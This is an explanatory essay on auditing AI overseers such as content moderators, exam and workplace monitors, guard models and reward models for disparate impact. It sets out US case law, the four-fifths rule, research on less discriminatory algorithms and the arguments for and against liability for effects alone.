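# Auditing AI Overseers for Disparate Impact

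## What AI overseers do and what disparate impact law says

An AI overseer is a system that monitors, filters or scores the conduct or output of people or other AI systems. YouTube uses one for its Restricted Mode, which schools can switch on to hide videos that the software has tagged as unsuitable for some audiences. If the software tags a harmless video, its maker loses viewers, and if it misses a gruesome or hateful one, pupils can watch it. Black, Hispanic and LGBTQ video-makers have sued YouTube's parent company, Google, arguing that the software wrongly restricts their videos but not similar videos by other people.

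Disparate impact is a rule from US employment law under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on one protected group, whatever the intent behind it. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait covered by anti-discrimination law, such as race, sex or disability. Courts and Congress developed the rule for hiring tests and promotion requirements, and it doesn't legally apply to most AI overseers. People who apply it to them are usually borrowing it as a standard for evaluation rather than making a legal claim.

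### Four kinds of overseer

Automated content moderators check the posts, comments, images and videos that people upload to a platform, and may remove them, hide them or cut off their advertising income. Most use a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) describes the common design, in which the classifier gives each piece of text a score and a threshold turns the score into a verdict of safe or unsafe. Whoever sets the threshold decides how readily the system marks text as unsafe. Platforms use these tools because people post far more than human moderators could review, though most large platforms, including YouTube, also use human reviewers.

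A second group of AI overseers monitors people directly. Exam software watches candidates through their webcams and flags those who look away from the screen or whose faces it cannot detect. School software scans pupils' messages for signs of self-harm or violence. Some employers use programs that rate staff by their keystrokes. A person flagged by one of these systems may lose an exam result or a job.

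Guard models are classifiers that screen what goes into or comes out of another AI model. One might block a request for bomb-making instructions before a chatbot answers it, or block the answer. Developers also use such classifiers to screen training data. Achara and Chhabra note that OpenAI's customers had to pass their data through the company's Moderation API, a classifier it offers as an online service, before they could fine-tune a GPT model (train it further on examples of their own). The same classifier can moderate a forum and guard a model. Related monitors look for misbehavior by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, rather than by people.

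Reward models are the least visible of the four because they shape what a chatbot learns to write and don't block anything. People, or sometimes another AI model, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. From many thousands of these comparisons, the reward model learns to give higher scores to the preferred kind of answer, and a developer then trains a chatbot to produce answers that score well. If the raters tended to mark down answers written in a certain dialect, the chatbot may learn to avoid that dialect with every later user, and those users would see no flag.

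### False flags and misses

An overseer that gives yes-or-no verdicts can be right in two ways and wrong in two. The table shows all four outcomes, with invented numbers for 1,000 posts by members of one group.

| | Overseer flags the post | Overseer lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Post breaks a rule | Correct flag: 15 | Miss: 5 |
| Post breaks no rule | False flag: 15 | Correct pass: 965 |

Twenty of these posts break a rule, so the group's base rate, its true share of violations, is 2%. The overseer flags 30 posts, which makes the flag rate 3% and the pass rate 97%. Half of its flags are false, and it misses a quarter of the violations.

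An overseer can hurt the people it is meant to protect, either by flagging harmless content or by missing harmful content. For example, a platform may run a hate-speech filter partly to protect its gay users. If the filter flags every use of the word "queer", it will take down gay users' posts about their own lives. If it catches slurs but misses coded jokes, some abuse aimed at those users will stay up. Achara and Chhabra warn that moderation classifiers may unfairly target marginalised groups or overlook them. A lower threshold for removal catches more abuse but also takes down more innocent posts, and a higher one does the reverse, so reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier.

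On a platform, false flags and misses tend to harm different people, since a false flag silences an author and a miss exposes a reader or a target to harm. In a school, both mistakes can harm the same child. A false flag may bring the police to the home of a pupil who wrote a gloomy poem, and a miss may leave a pupil in real danger without help.

### Griggs and liability without intent

The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971; full text on FindLaw), in which thirteen Black employees at a power station in Draper, North Carolina, challenged two requirements for the company's better jobs: a high school diploma and passing scores on two standard aptitude tests. New recruits needed both, while existing staff could transfer with either. The company had earlier kept Black workers in its Labor department by open policy, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job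 in any of the other four departments. It introduced the tests on 2 July 1965, the day that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination, took effect.

The same conditions applied to everyone but affected Black and white people differently. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another employer's case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two.

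The Supreme Court accepted the Court of Appeals' finding that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate, but still ruled for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for a unanimous Court that the Act also bars practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Good intentions did not excuse a requirement unrelated to the work. Duke Power lost on that point because it had adopted the diploma and test requirements without seriously studying whether they predicted performance, and white employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do the jobs well and win promotion. The company argued that the Act expressly allowed professionally developed ability tests, but the Court agreed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, that this covered only tests related to the job.

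Disparate treatment, the more familiar wrong, means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, and a worker who alleges it has to prove the reason behind the decision. In a disparate impact case, the worker doesn't have to prove the reason, and the two sides argue about effects and whether the employer can justify them. An employer trying to avoid one kind of liability can incur the other. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had outscored the others and the city feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost that suit.

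### The three steps

For two decades after *Griggs*, judges developed the doctrine case by case. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made it harder for workers to win by requiring them to prove that a practice lacked a business justification. Congress reversed that requirement in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote the doctrine into Title VII. A case now follows three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel lays out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that rejects the EEOC's reading of the doctrine as unconstitutional.

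In a hypothetical case, a call centre uses software to score recorded calls for clarity and dismisses staff whose scores stay low. Staff born abroad lose their jobs at twice the rate of other staff.

The dismissed workers must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. An imbalanced workforce does not prove this on its own. In *Wards Cove*, white workers held most of the better jobs at an Alaskan salmon cannery and non-white workers held most of the cannery-line jobs, but the Court still required the plaintiffs to identify the practice responsible. Congress left that requirement in place in 1991. So the call-centre workers would have to trace the dismissals to the clarity scores and rule out other causes, such as a difference in shifts.

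The burden then moves to the employer, which must show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. *Select Issues* (2023), the EEOC's guidance on software and AI in employment decisions, interpreted this to mean that the practice is necessary to the safe and efficient performance of the job and measures skills for that particular job. A score based on whether callers understand the agent might meet that standard, but one based on how close the agent's accent is to the local accent probably would not.

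If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve it equally well with a smaller disparity. This step matters more for software than it did for printed tests. The EEOC pointed out that developing an algorithm may produce several versions that work about equally well, and that an employer that considered a less discriminatory version but did not adopt it may be liable. For the call centre, the alternative might be a different threshold or a version trained on a wider range of accents.

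### The four-fifths rule

The statute does not specify how large a disparity must be. Enforcement agencies supplied a figure in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC's 2024 text of the guidelines generally treats a group's selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the agencies' other name for disparate impact.

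In an example from the EEOC's 2023 guidance, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores, and 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 48/80, or 60%, and 12/40, or 30%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 50%, well below the 80% threshold. To meet it, the Black applicants would have needed a selection rate of at least 48%, so at least 20 of them would have had to advance.

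The guidelines allow exceptions to this rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically significant (a difference this large would rarely arise by chance if the groups faced equal odds) and practically significant (large enough to matter). A larger gap may not count if it is based on only a few people. The EEOC warned employers in 2023 that meeting the four-fifths rule might not be enough to show that a procedure is lawful, because courts often prefer a test of statistical significance. The rule also works poorly for overseers that flag only a small share of people, since nearly everyone in every group passes.

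Another provision applies when an overseer is one stage in a longer process, as when software flags and a human decides. The agencies look first at the overall result of the process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they will not usually examine the separate components. They could therefore miss a skewed flagging tool if human reviewers were correcting its results.

European law has a close counterpart called indirect discrimination. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans any apparently neutral practice that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The ban covers goods and services as well as jobs.

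### Which overseers the law reaches

Title VII applies directly to the monitors that employers run. The EEOC's 2023 guidance lists monitoring among the employment practices that the Act covers, and gives software that rates employees by their keystrokes as an example of an algorithmic decision-making tool. The 1978 guidelines apply to any measure that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision, so they cover a keystroke score used in a decision to dismiss someone. In the EEOC's view, an employer may be liable for a vendor's product even if the vendor wrongly assured it that the product had no unequal effects.

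Whether Title VII covers a system depends on how it is used. Title VII doesn't cover a classifier that moderates a public forum, but if a company runs the same classifier on its employees' chat messages and disciplines them based on the results, the three steps apply.

The law is less certain for exam and school monitors. Schools and universities that take federal money are covered by Title VI of the same Act, which applies to race, colour and national origin. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII but not Title VI, and the Justice Department reads Title VI as banning only intentional discrimination. Disability statutes have their own tests.

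Platform moderators are even further from the reach of disparate impact law, as the suits against YouTube show. In *Newman v. Google*, which began in 2020, African American and Hispanic creators relied on section 1981, a federal law against race discrimination in contracts that requires proof of intent. Judge Lucy Koh dismissed the case the next year, reasoning that so many of the plaintiffs' videos were still freely available and able to earn money that race was unlikely to be the motive. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes this reasoning and agrees with the result in *Court Rejects Lawsuit Alleging YouTube Engaged in Racially Biased Content Moderation* (2021). The inference about motive is sensible, but it would do little for YouTube in a disparate impact case, because a filter can restrict one group's videos three times as often as another's and still leave most of the first group's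 videos alone.

The creators tried again before Judge Vince Chhabria. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Third Amended Complaint* (2022), he rejected the section 1981 claim for the same lack of intent. He also dismissed a claim under California's Unruh Act, a civil rights law that binds businesses, calling it functionally identical to the section 1981 claim.

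That left a contract claim. In 2021 YouTube had added a sentence to its Community Guidelines saying it applies them "to everyone equally". In FindLaw's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, from November 2022, Chhabria reasoned that if users of all kinds suffer wrong decisions with similar regularity, YouTube is not treating the plaintiffs differently. The case ended in August 2023 with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint* (2023). By then Chhabria accepted that the sentence was an enforceable promise, and he called the general idea that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race "certainly plausible". But he found the creators' main evidence useless. It was a chart that compared 32 of their restricted videos with 58 unrestricted ones, 26 of which came from large corporations that the creators had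 counted as white.

The LGBTQ creators in *Divino v. Google* got slightly further. In 2022 the court called their allegations of intentional discrimination "very thin" but enough to state a claim under the Unruh Act (Goldman 2022, *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube’s Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation*). They alleged, among other things, that YouTube had restricted videos about matters as innocuous as drinking tea. The claim still failed because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for decisions about publishing other people's content. A last contract-based claim failed in July 2023. Goldman explains in *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube* that the creators had sued in 2019, two years before YouTube made the promise they wanted to enforce.

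YouTube did not have to justify an unequal effect in either case. The creators had no statute under which the effect alone would support a claim, so the judges never considered whether the filter served a real need or whether a fairer one would have met it.

Guard models and reward models are even further removed from employment decisions, because they judge text, often text written by a machine. Applying the doctrine to them requires deciding whose outcomes to compare, since the people who wrote the text, the people it describes and the people who later use the chatbot may belong to different groups. It also requires a substitute for business necessity where there is no job. Failures to flag harmful text may be the hardest part to fit into the doctrine, because the injured person in a hiring case is someone the employer rejected, while a filter that leaves abuse online can injure people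 without rejecting anyone.

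## The case for disparate impact as the standard

The simplest argument for judging AI overseers by their effects is that they may have no intentions. A claim of disparate treatment depends on why someone acted. A classifier that hides a video may do so only because the video's score is above a threshold, and the engineers who built the classifier may never have thought about the video creator's race. Supporters of disparate impact add that the standard lets operators keep a system with unequal effects if they can justify those effects, and that a fairer alternative is easier to find for software than for most other practices.

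### Liability without intent

Many areas of law make liability depend on intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that such rules could let people escape liability by using AI programs, which lack human-like intentions. They propose that the law presume a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people who design and run it to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of intent.

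Courts sometimes have good reason to consider a person's mental state. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in an online threats case to show that the defendant understood he was putting others in fear, because people who worry about a mistaken prosecution may censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

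A supervisor who marks down foreign-born staff out of prejudice exposes the employer to a disparate treatment claim. If the employer replaces him with software trained on his old ratings, the same staff may get the same low marks without anyone intending it. A disparate impact test covers both cases because it is based on effects.

Ayres and Balkin apply their argument to defamation and copyright and usually favour reasonable care as the standard, so their work supports dropping intent more than it supports disparate impact. Their premise is also open to challenge. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) draws on experiments in which AI agents held on to goals and formed strategies, and it sets out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. That approach might suit an AI agent that monitors other agents, though it seems a poor fit for a classifier that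 only produces a score. Under a disparate impact standard, a court wouldn't have to decide whether either system acted intentionally.

Intent is also hard to prove even when it exists. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, makes this point in a 2026 report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of US civil rights groups. Companies often keep their data and model designs secret, and some models are too complex for even their creators to understand, so an outsider may never learn that a system uses race or sex. A disparate impact suit gives the plaintiff access to internal evidence, which may reveal intentional discrimination.

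Bains's example is Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, who applied for more than 100 jobs through the screening platform Workday and got none of them. One rejection came within an hour. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had too little evidence of intent, but let his disparate impact claims go ahead. The ruling did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates, but Mobley got a chance to find out only because he could sue for disparate impact.

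### What the operator has to justify

Critics often describe disparate impact as a rule that punishes any difference between groups. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025 to end the use of the doctrine as far as possible, asserts that it creates "a near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination". The Leadership Conference's *Trump’s Executive Order*, a chapter of the same report, rejects that description. (The order also calls the doctrine unconstitutional, which is a separate objection.)

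The reply is that, under the three steps, a disparity alone is not enough for liability. At the first step, according to Bains, courts typically look for a difference that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and they compare the people an employer selected with those who were qualified and available, not with the whole population. For a content moderator, the closest equivalent to qualified applicants may be authors whose posts break no rule.

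The Leadership Conference adds that companies acting in good faith usually have little trouble showing business necessity, and that proving a workable alternative can be complicated and expensive for the plaintiff.

The order also claims that the doctrine forces companies into racial balancing. The Leadership Conference answers that Title VII bans quotas, and that quotas make little sense where decisions are not zero-sum, such as predicting a patient's cancer risk. Most moderation decisions aren't zero-sum either, since restoring one person's post doesn't require removing someone else's. Human review is an exception if reviewers have limited time, because spending more of it on one group's appeals leaves less for another's.

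The second step is attractive for overseers mainly because the operator must explain itself, which Google never had to do in the YouTube cases. A user whose post disappears usually can't see the score, the threshold or the results of any tests.

A tenant-screening case shows how much that explanation can matter. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, had paid her rent for 16 years without a problem, but her application was rejected because of a scoring system from SafeRent Solutions. According to Bains, the algorithm did not properly account for vouchers, under which a housing authority would pay about 73% of the rent. This disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants, who hold a large share of vouchers. SafeRent could have counted the vouchers, which would probably also have made its scores a better guide to who could pay.

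### Many equally accurate models

Most cases have no such obvious mistake to correct, but there may still be a fairer model that works as well. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a model that gets one person in ten wrong. In a group of ten people, the mistake could be about any one of them, so there are ten possible models, all 90% accurate. In a larger population, there are far more ways to distribute the mistakes, and some spread them more evenly across groups than others.

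Models that are equally accurate at the same task can differ in how large a disparity they produce. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Because of it, Black and colleagues argue, a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists when a model has a disparate impact. Developers are unlikely to find one by accident, though. Each choice they make about data, inputs and training settings rules out other models, and if they compare only accuracy, they won't notice that an equally accurate version has a smaller disparity.

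Some searches have succeeded. Black and colleagues cite Amanda Coston and others, who studied a tool for predicting reoffending and found models within 1% of its accuracy that reduced the racial disparity in selection rates by more than 10%. Black and colleagues also describe a longer search at Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess borrowers and agreed in 2020 to let an independent monitor examine its model.

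The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted its training settings. It measured the uncertainty in the original model's performance and treated alternatives within that range as performing equally well. Several of these reduced the disparity. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy. The search had taken almost two years, and by then Upstart had replaced the model under examination. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* has five authors, two of whom advised the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a party to the agreement, so those two are not neutral about who was right.

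Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a much simpler search. They trained models to predict which people in a standard dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, and retrained each type of model on random samples of the same data. They picked the version, out of 100, with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of data, then tested it on a third. For decision trees, the gap was about 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average for the 100 versions, with no significant loss of performance. For random forests, which combine many trees, the gap was about one point smaller and performance improved slightly. For logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, the gap was 1.7 points smaller but performance fell.

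The same method had no significant effect on a smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny. None of these examples involves a moderator or a guard model. Multiplicity should apply to moderators and guard models too, since they also make mistakes that a different model would distribute differently, but an operator would have to measure how much it could gain.

### Deciding what counts as an alternative

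Laufer and colleagues point out that a plaintiff who already knows the outcomes in past data can write a rule that fits one dataset perfectly and shows no disparity on another, but would be useless for new cases. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that is reasonably projected to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller difference in selection rates. Judging whether a projection is reasonable takes some knowledge of how the model was built, and a complex model that fits old data well deserves more suspicion than a simple one.

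They also work out when accuracy and equality really do conflict. They score a model by its true positive rate (the share of real violations it catches, for an overseer) minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the weight on false positives. A perfect model scores 1. If group 1 has the higher base rate, there is some decision rule with no disparity that does at least as well as the existing model, provided that the existing model scores no higher than:

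U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of violations and innocent items, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates. The flag rates can be equalised by leaving some of group 1's violations unflagged or by flagging some of group 2's innocent items, and the bracket corresponds to whichever adds less error.

Suppose each group writes 10,000 posts, of which 200 in group 1 and 100 in group 2 break a rule. A perfect filter would flag exactly those posts. To flag the same number from each group, a filter would have to miss 100 violations or wrongly flag 100 innocent posts. If every mistake counts equally, U* is about 0.67, the score of a filter that makes 100 mistakes. For any filter that makes at least that many, there is in theory another that is equally accurate and flags the same number from each group.

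Laufer and colleagues conclude that this limit matters only for models that are already extremely accurate. But overseers can reach it sooner than that suggests, because violations are rare. A filter that flagged none of these 20,000 posts would make only 300 mistakes, so it would be 98.5% accurate. A filter that caught 240 of the 300 violations and wrongly flagged 30 posts would make 90 mistakes, and its operator could not close the whole gap without more mistakes. In theory, the operator could still close most of it, because an ideal filter that made 90 mistakes could flag 110 posts from one group and 100 from the other.

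In practice, nobody can place mistakes so precisely. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but that a developer with full information about the population can efficiently find one very close to it. This supports a duty to look for a substantially less discriminatory model, but weighs against a duty to find the least discriminatory one.

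### Alternatives for an overseer

The easiest alternative for a moderator is often to change its threshold, which requires no retraining. Raising the threshold spares posts that scored just above the old one, which will help one group most if its innocent posts cluster there, but the filter will also miss more violations. Setting a separate threshold for each group would invite a complaint of disparate treatment.

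Retraining on relabelled data addresses the cause more directly. Bains cites a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues that found annotators had disproportionately labelled tweets in Black vernacular English as offensive or abusive. Models trained on those labels then flagged such tweets disproportionately often. An operator could ask people who know the dialect to relabel the tweets. It would also have to test the retrained model against the new labels, because the model's corrections would count as mistakes under the old ones. A biased model can therefore satisfy a rule requiring equal accuracy if the test data contain the same bias.

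A third option is to have people check what the filter removes. Suppose two groups each write 10,000 innocent posts, and the filter removes 1% of group A's and 3% of group B's. Reviewers then restore 80% of the innocent posts that the filter removed.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Innocent posts the filter removes | 100 | 300 | 200 | 3 |
| Innocent posts the review restores | 80 | 240 | | |
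| Innocent posts that stay down | 20 | 60 | 40 | 3 |

The review spares 240 of group B's posts and cuts the gap by four-fifths. Laufer and colleagues measure disparity as a difference, and by that measure the review is clearly a less discriminatory alternative. But the ratio is unchanged, since an innocent post from group B is still three times as likely to stay down.

The gap is the better guide to how much harm the review prevents. Relying on the ratio alone can favor a harsher filter. A filter that removed 500 innocent posts from group A and 900 from group B would have a ratio of only 1.8, although it would remove more innocent posts from both groups and double the original gap. The ratio is still useful as a sign that whatever skewed the filter remains. If reviewers who knew group B's dialect restored 270 of its posts instead of 240, 30 would stay removed, and the ratio would fall to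 1.5.

Reviewers also sometimes restore posts that broke the rules. Suppose the filter correctly removed 400 such posts and the reviewers restore 5% of them. They would have to read 800 posts, and would restore 320 innocent ones and 20 violations. If those 20 posts abuse members of group B, the review protects the group's authors but exposes its readers to some abuse.

It is uncertain whether the law would accept this as an alternative, even in employment, where Boston police officers litigated over follow-up checks for a drug test. Some courts require an alternative to be as effective as the employer's existing practice. Black and colleagues think "comparable" is the better reading of Title VII, because in 1991 Congress rejected the stricter approach of *Wards Cove*. Courts have accepted that an employer may have to bear some extra administrative cost, though a very high cost can rule out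 an alternative. In a 1971 decision, the EEOC said the expense an employer can reasonably be expected to bear rises with the extent of the impact. On that view, a platform should pay for more review if its filter wrongly silences thousands of people than if it silences a dozen.

### Whether every accurate model is necessary

The Leadership Conference offers the reassurance that honest companies usually pass the second step, but if almost any working model passes, the operator's burden is light. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) identified this problem early. An employer can justify a practice by showing that it predicts future job performance, and the paper points out that data mining is designed to find exactly such statistical relationships. A model could therefore reproduce the effects of past discrimination and still count as a business necessity.

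The problem is worse for a moderator trained on human labels. Its operator can show that it predicts those labels accurately, but this proves only that the model agrees with its annotators. Their labels may be biased, as they were for the tweets that Sap and colleagues studied.

One response is to require more than accurate prediction. Scherer, King and Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, would judge a hiring algorithm by whether it rests on the essential and important functions of the job, which the employer must identify through a proper analysis. A platform could similarly start from the harm a rule is meant to prevent. If the rule bans threats, the platform would have to show that its filter finds threats, not just that it accurately predicts which posts annotators disliked.

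Black and colleagues propose another way to strengthen the second step. They argue that a model isn't "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally good one with less disparity, so the operator should have to prove that it searched. On the usual account, the plaintiff has to show an alternative at the third step, but there is some precedent for their view. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), a federal appeals court held that a practice is a business necessity only if there is no acceptable alternative, and under the 1978 guidelines employers should investigate alternatives when they validate a test. No court had applied such a duty to algorithms when Black and colleagues wrote, and they limit their proposal to jobs, housing and credit.

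The argument for placing the duty on the operator is mostly practical. Developers already compare many models before choosing one, so measuring disparity at the same time adds relatively little work. Someone harmed by the model would need its code, its training data and expert help to do the same. The duty is to make a reasonable search and record when and why the search stopped.

Scherer and his co-authors prefer a narrower rule, under which plaintiffs could win at the third step only if the employer had considered a fairer algorithm and rejected it. They think it unfair to hold an employer retroactively liable for not knowing about a model that someone found later. But their rule gives operators a reason not to look for fairer models, and it could make an operator liable even after a careful search. In one of the random forest tests by Laufer and colleagues, the version that seemed fairest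 during the search was the fairest on new data only 37% of the time, so an honest developer will often have rejected a model that later proves fairer. A duty to conduct a reasonable search avoids both problems, although courts would have to decide how much searching is enough.

### When the purpose is safety

Safety is a stronger justification than most, as two federal appeals court decisions from 1993 on beard bans show. Many Black men have a skin condition that makes shaving painful or impossible, so these bans exclude Black men more often than white men. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska*, the court ruled against a pizza company that banned beards for its delivery drivers, because it could easily have made a medical exception. In *Fitzpatrick v. City of Atlanta*, the court upheld a similar ban for firefighters, whose breathing masks need a tight seal against the skin. The firefighters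 proposed very short beards as an alternative but couldn't show that these were safe.

An employer that cites safety to justify a practice still has to show that the practice makes people safer. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), a food company argued that its strength test, which excluded many women, reduced injuries. But injuries had begun to fall before the company introduced the test, and Dial lost. Black and colleagues note that the court expected Dial to show that other measures could not have produced the same results. An operator that defends a strict guard model on safety grounds should likewise be able to show that the model catches dangerous material that a less skewed version would miss.

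The harder question is how much a miss should count. In the second-review example, the reviewers restored 320 innocent posts and 20 violations, or 16 innocent posts for every violation. If one miss does more harm than 16 false flags, the review does more harm than good. That is plausible for credible threats to kill someone, but hard to believe for mild insults. An operator could make almost any disparity look necessary by claiming that misses are catastrophic.

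Auditors can check this by having the operator state the weight before anyone measures the disparity, and then comparing that weight with the operator's other choices. A company that calls every miss a disaster but won't pay for a better classifier probably doesn't believe its own figure. Auditors can also apply the test separately to each kind of danger. A platform might reasonably keep a strict threshold for bomb-making instructions, but that would not justify the same threshold for swearing.

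## The case against liability for effects alone

Opponents of disparate impact liability object to requiring operators to justify unequal effects at all. In their view, a filter that applies one rule to everyone already treats people equally, so its operator owes no explanation if one group's posts score higher. They also think the requirement does harm, because an operator worried about unequal results may start making decisions by race.

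### The firefighters' exams

Opponents usually cite New Haven's promotion exams for firefighters, whose results the city threw out. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant exam, the pass rates were 58.1% for white candidates, 31.6% for Black candidates and 20% for Hispanic candidates. On both exams, the Black and Hispanic pass rates were far below four-fifths of the white rate.

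In *Ricci*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) accepted that gaps this large were enough to start a disparate impact case, but found no strong evidence that New Haven would have lost one. The company that wrote the exams had analysed both jobs in detail. The city suggested it could have counted the oral exam for 70% of the mark instead of 40%, which would have brought three Black candidates into consideration, but it had no evidence that this would be an equally good way to choose officers.

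Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but warned that the Court, by deciding only how two parts of a statute fit together, had postponed "the evil day" when it must decide whether disparate impact is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. He reasoned that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not require employers to do so. Yet Title VII often requires employers to examine the racial results of their policies and change the policies because of them, which he described as "a racial thumb on the scales". The law does not impose quotas, but he argued that an employer who designs its hiring to reach a racial target is still discriminating, "just one step up the chain".

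Scalia saw one possible way to save the law, which was for courts to treat a disparity as evidence that helps to "smoke out" employers who discriminate on purpose. He doubted that Title VII worked this way, because it arguably gives no defence to an employer who acted in good faith.

### A disparity in nearly every rule

The pressure that worried Scalia matters more if disparities are common, and Gail Heriot, a law professor and former member of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, argues that they are almost universal. *Brief Amici Curiae of Gail Heriot and Peter Kirsanow*, filed in a housing case that the Supreme Court decided in 2015, notes that Unitarians are more likely than Baptists to have degrees, that Cambodian Americans are more likely than others to have worked in a doughnut shop, and that the five top-earning jockeys in North America in 2012 were all Hispanic men. If every requirement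 disadvantages some group, every requirement is suspect until the employer justifies it, which is the claim in the title of Heriot (2020), *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*.

Heriot and Kirsanow think the four-fifths rule is little help. With many ethnic groups to compare, at least one will usually have a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's, and an employer can't know the rates until it has used a job requirement. Dropping a requirement also helps some groups at the expense of others. If an employer stops checking criminal records, groups with more convictions gain, while women and Quakers lose an advantage.

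Their point applies more strongly to a content moderator, which may judge people of every nationality, religion and dialect. Some group will always have the highest flag rate. Even a sensible rule, such as a ban on selling guns, probably removes more posts by men than by women.

Still, an unequal effect is a minor problem for an operator that can easily justify the practice, so the argument depends on justification, the second step, being hard. Heriot and Kirsanow say it is. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study by an industrial psychologist whom the employer had hired to validate its tests, and Heriot and Kirsanow doubt that any but the largest employers have enough data to do better. This complaint is fair for a small firm, but a platform that screens millions of posts has plenty of data and can check its filter against a labelled sample at any time.

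Critics also warn that the doctrine may hurt the people it is meant to help. They cite Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll, who analysed interviews with just over 3,000 employers in four cities in the early 1990s. Among employers unwilling to hire people with criminal records, those who checked records were 10.7% more likely to have recently hired a Black applicant. One explanation is that employers who didn't check relied on racial stereotypes. Something similar could happen if a school switched off software that scans messages for threats and left teachers to guess which pupils were dangerous. An audit should therefore compare an overseer with whatever would replace it, though the replacement might be fairer.

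### The Justice Department's opinion

Under President Trump, these arguments became federal policy. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), directed every agency to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and to review open cases that relied on them. It also argued that fear of lawsuits stops employers from using tests that would match people to suitable jobs.

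An executive order can't repeal a statute. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The Office of Legal Counsel replied on 9 June that they were not, but could be if read much more narrowly.

The opinion starts from Scalia's premise that nearly every hiring practice has an unequal effect on some group, so fear of liability pushes employers to act on race. On this view, the government may not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids it to do directly. The opinion adds that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

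The opinion then adopts the reading that Scalia had suggested and doubted, under which disparate impact is only a way to identify practices that are likely to reflect intent. It relies mainly on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only when there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The workers in *Griggs* won without proving intent, which is an obvious difficulty for this reading. The opinion responds that Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests had at least raised a serious risk of intentional discrimination.

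This reading makes all three steps harder for the person challenging a practice. From the first court filing onwards, the challenger has to show that the particular practice caused the disparity. The employer then needs to show only that the practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid purpose, and the opinion presumes that common requirements are related to the job. Its examples include aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the kinds of requirement that Duke Power failed to justify. Finally, the challenger must produce an alternative that works just as well and is no more costly or burdensome. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

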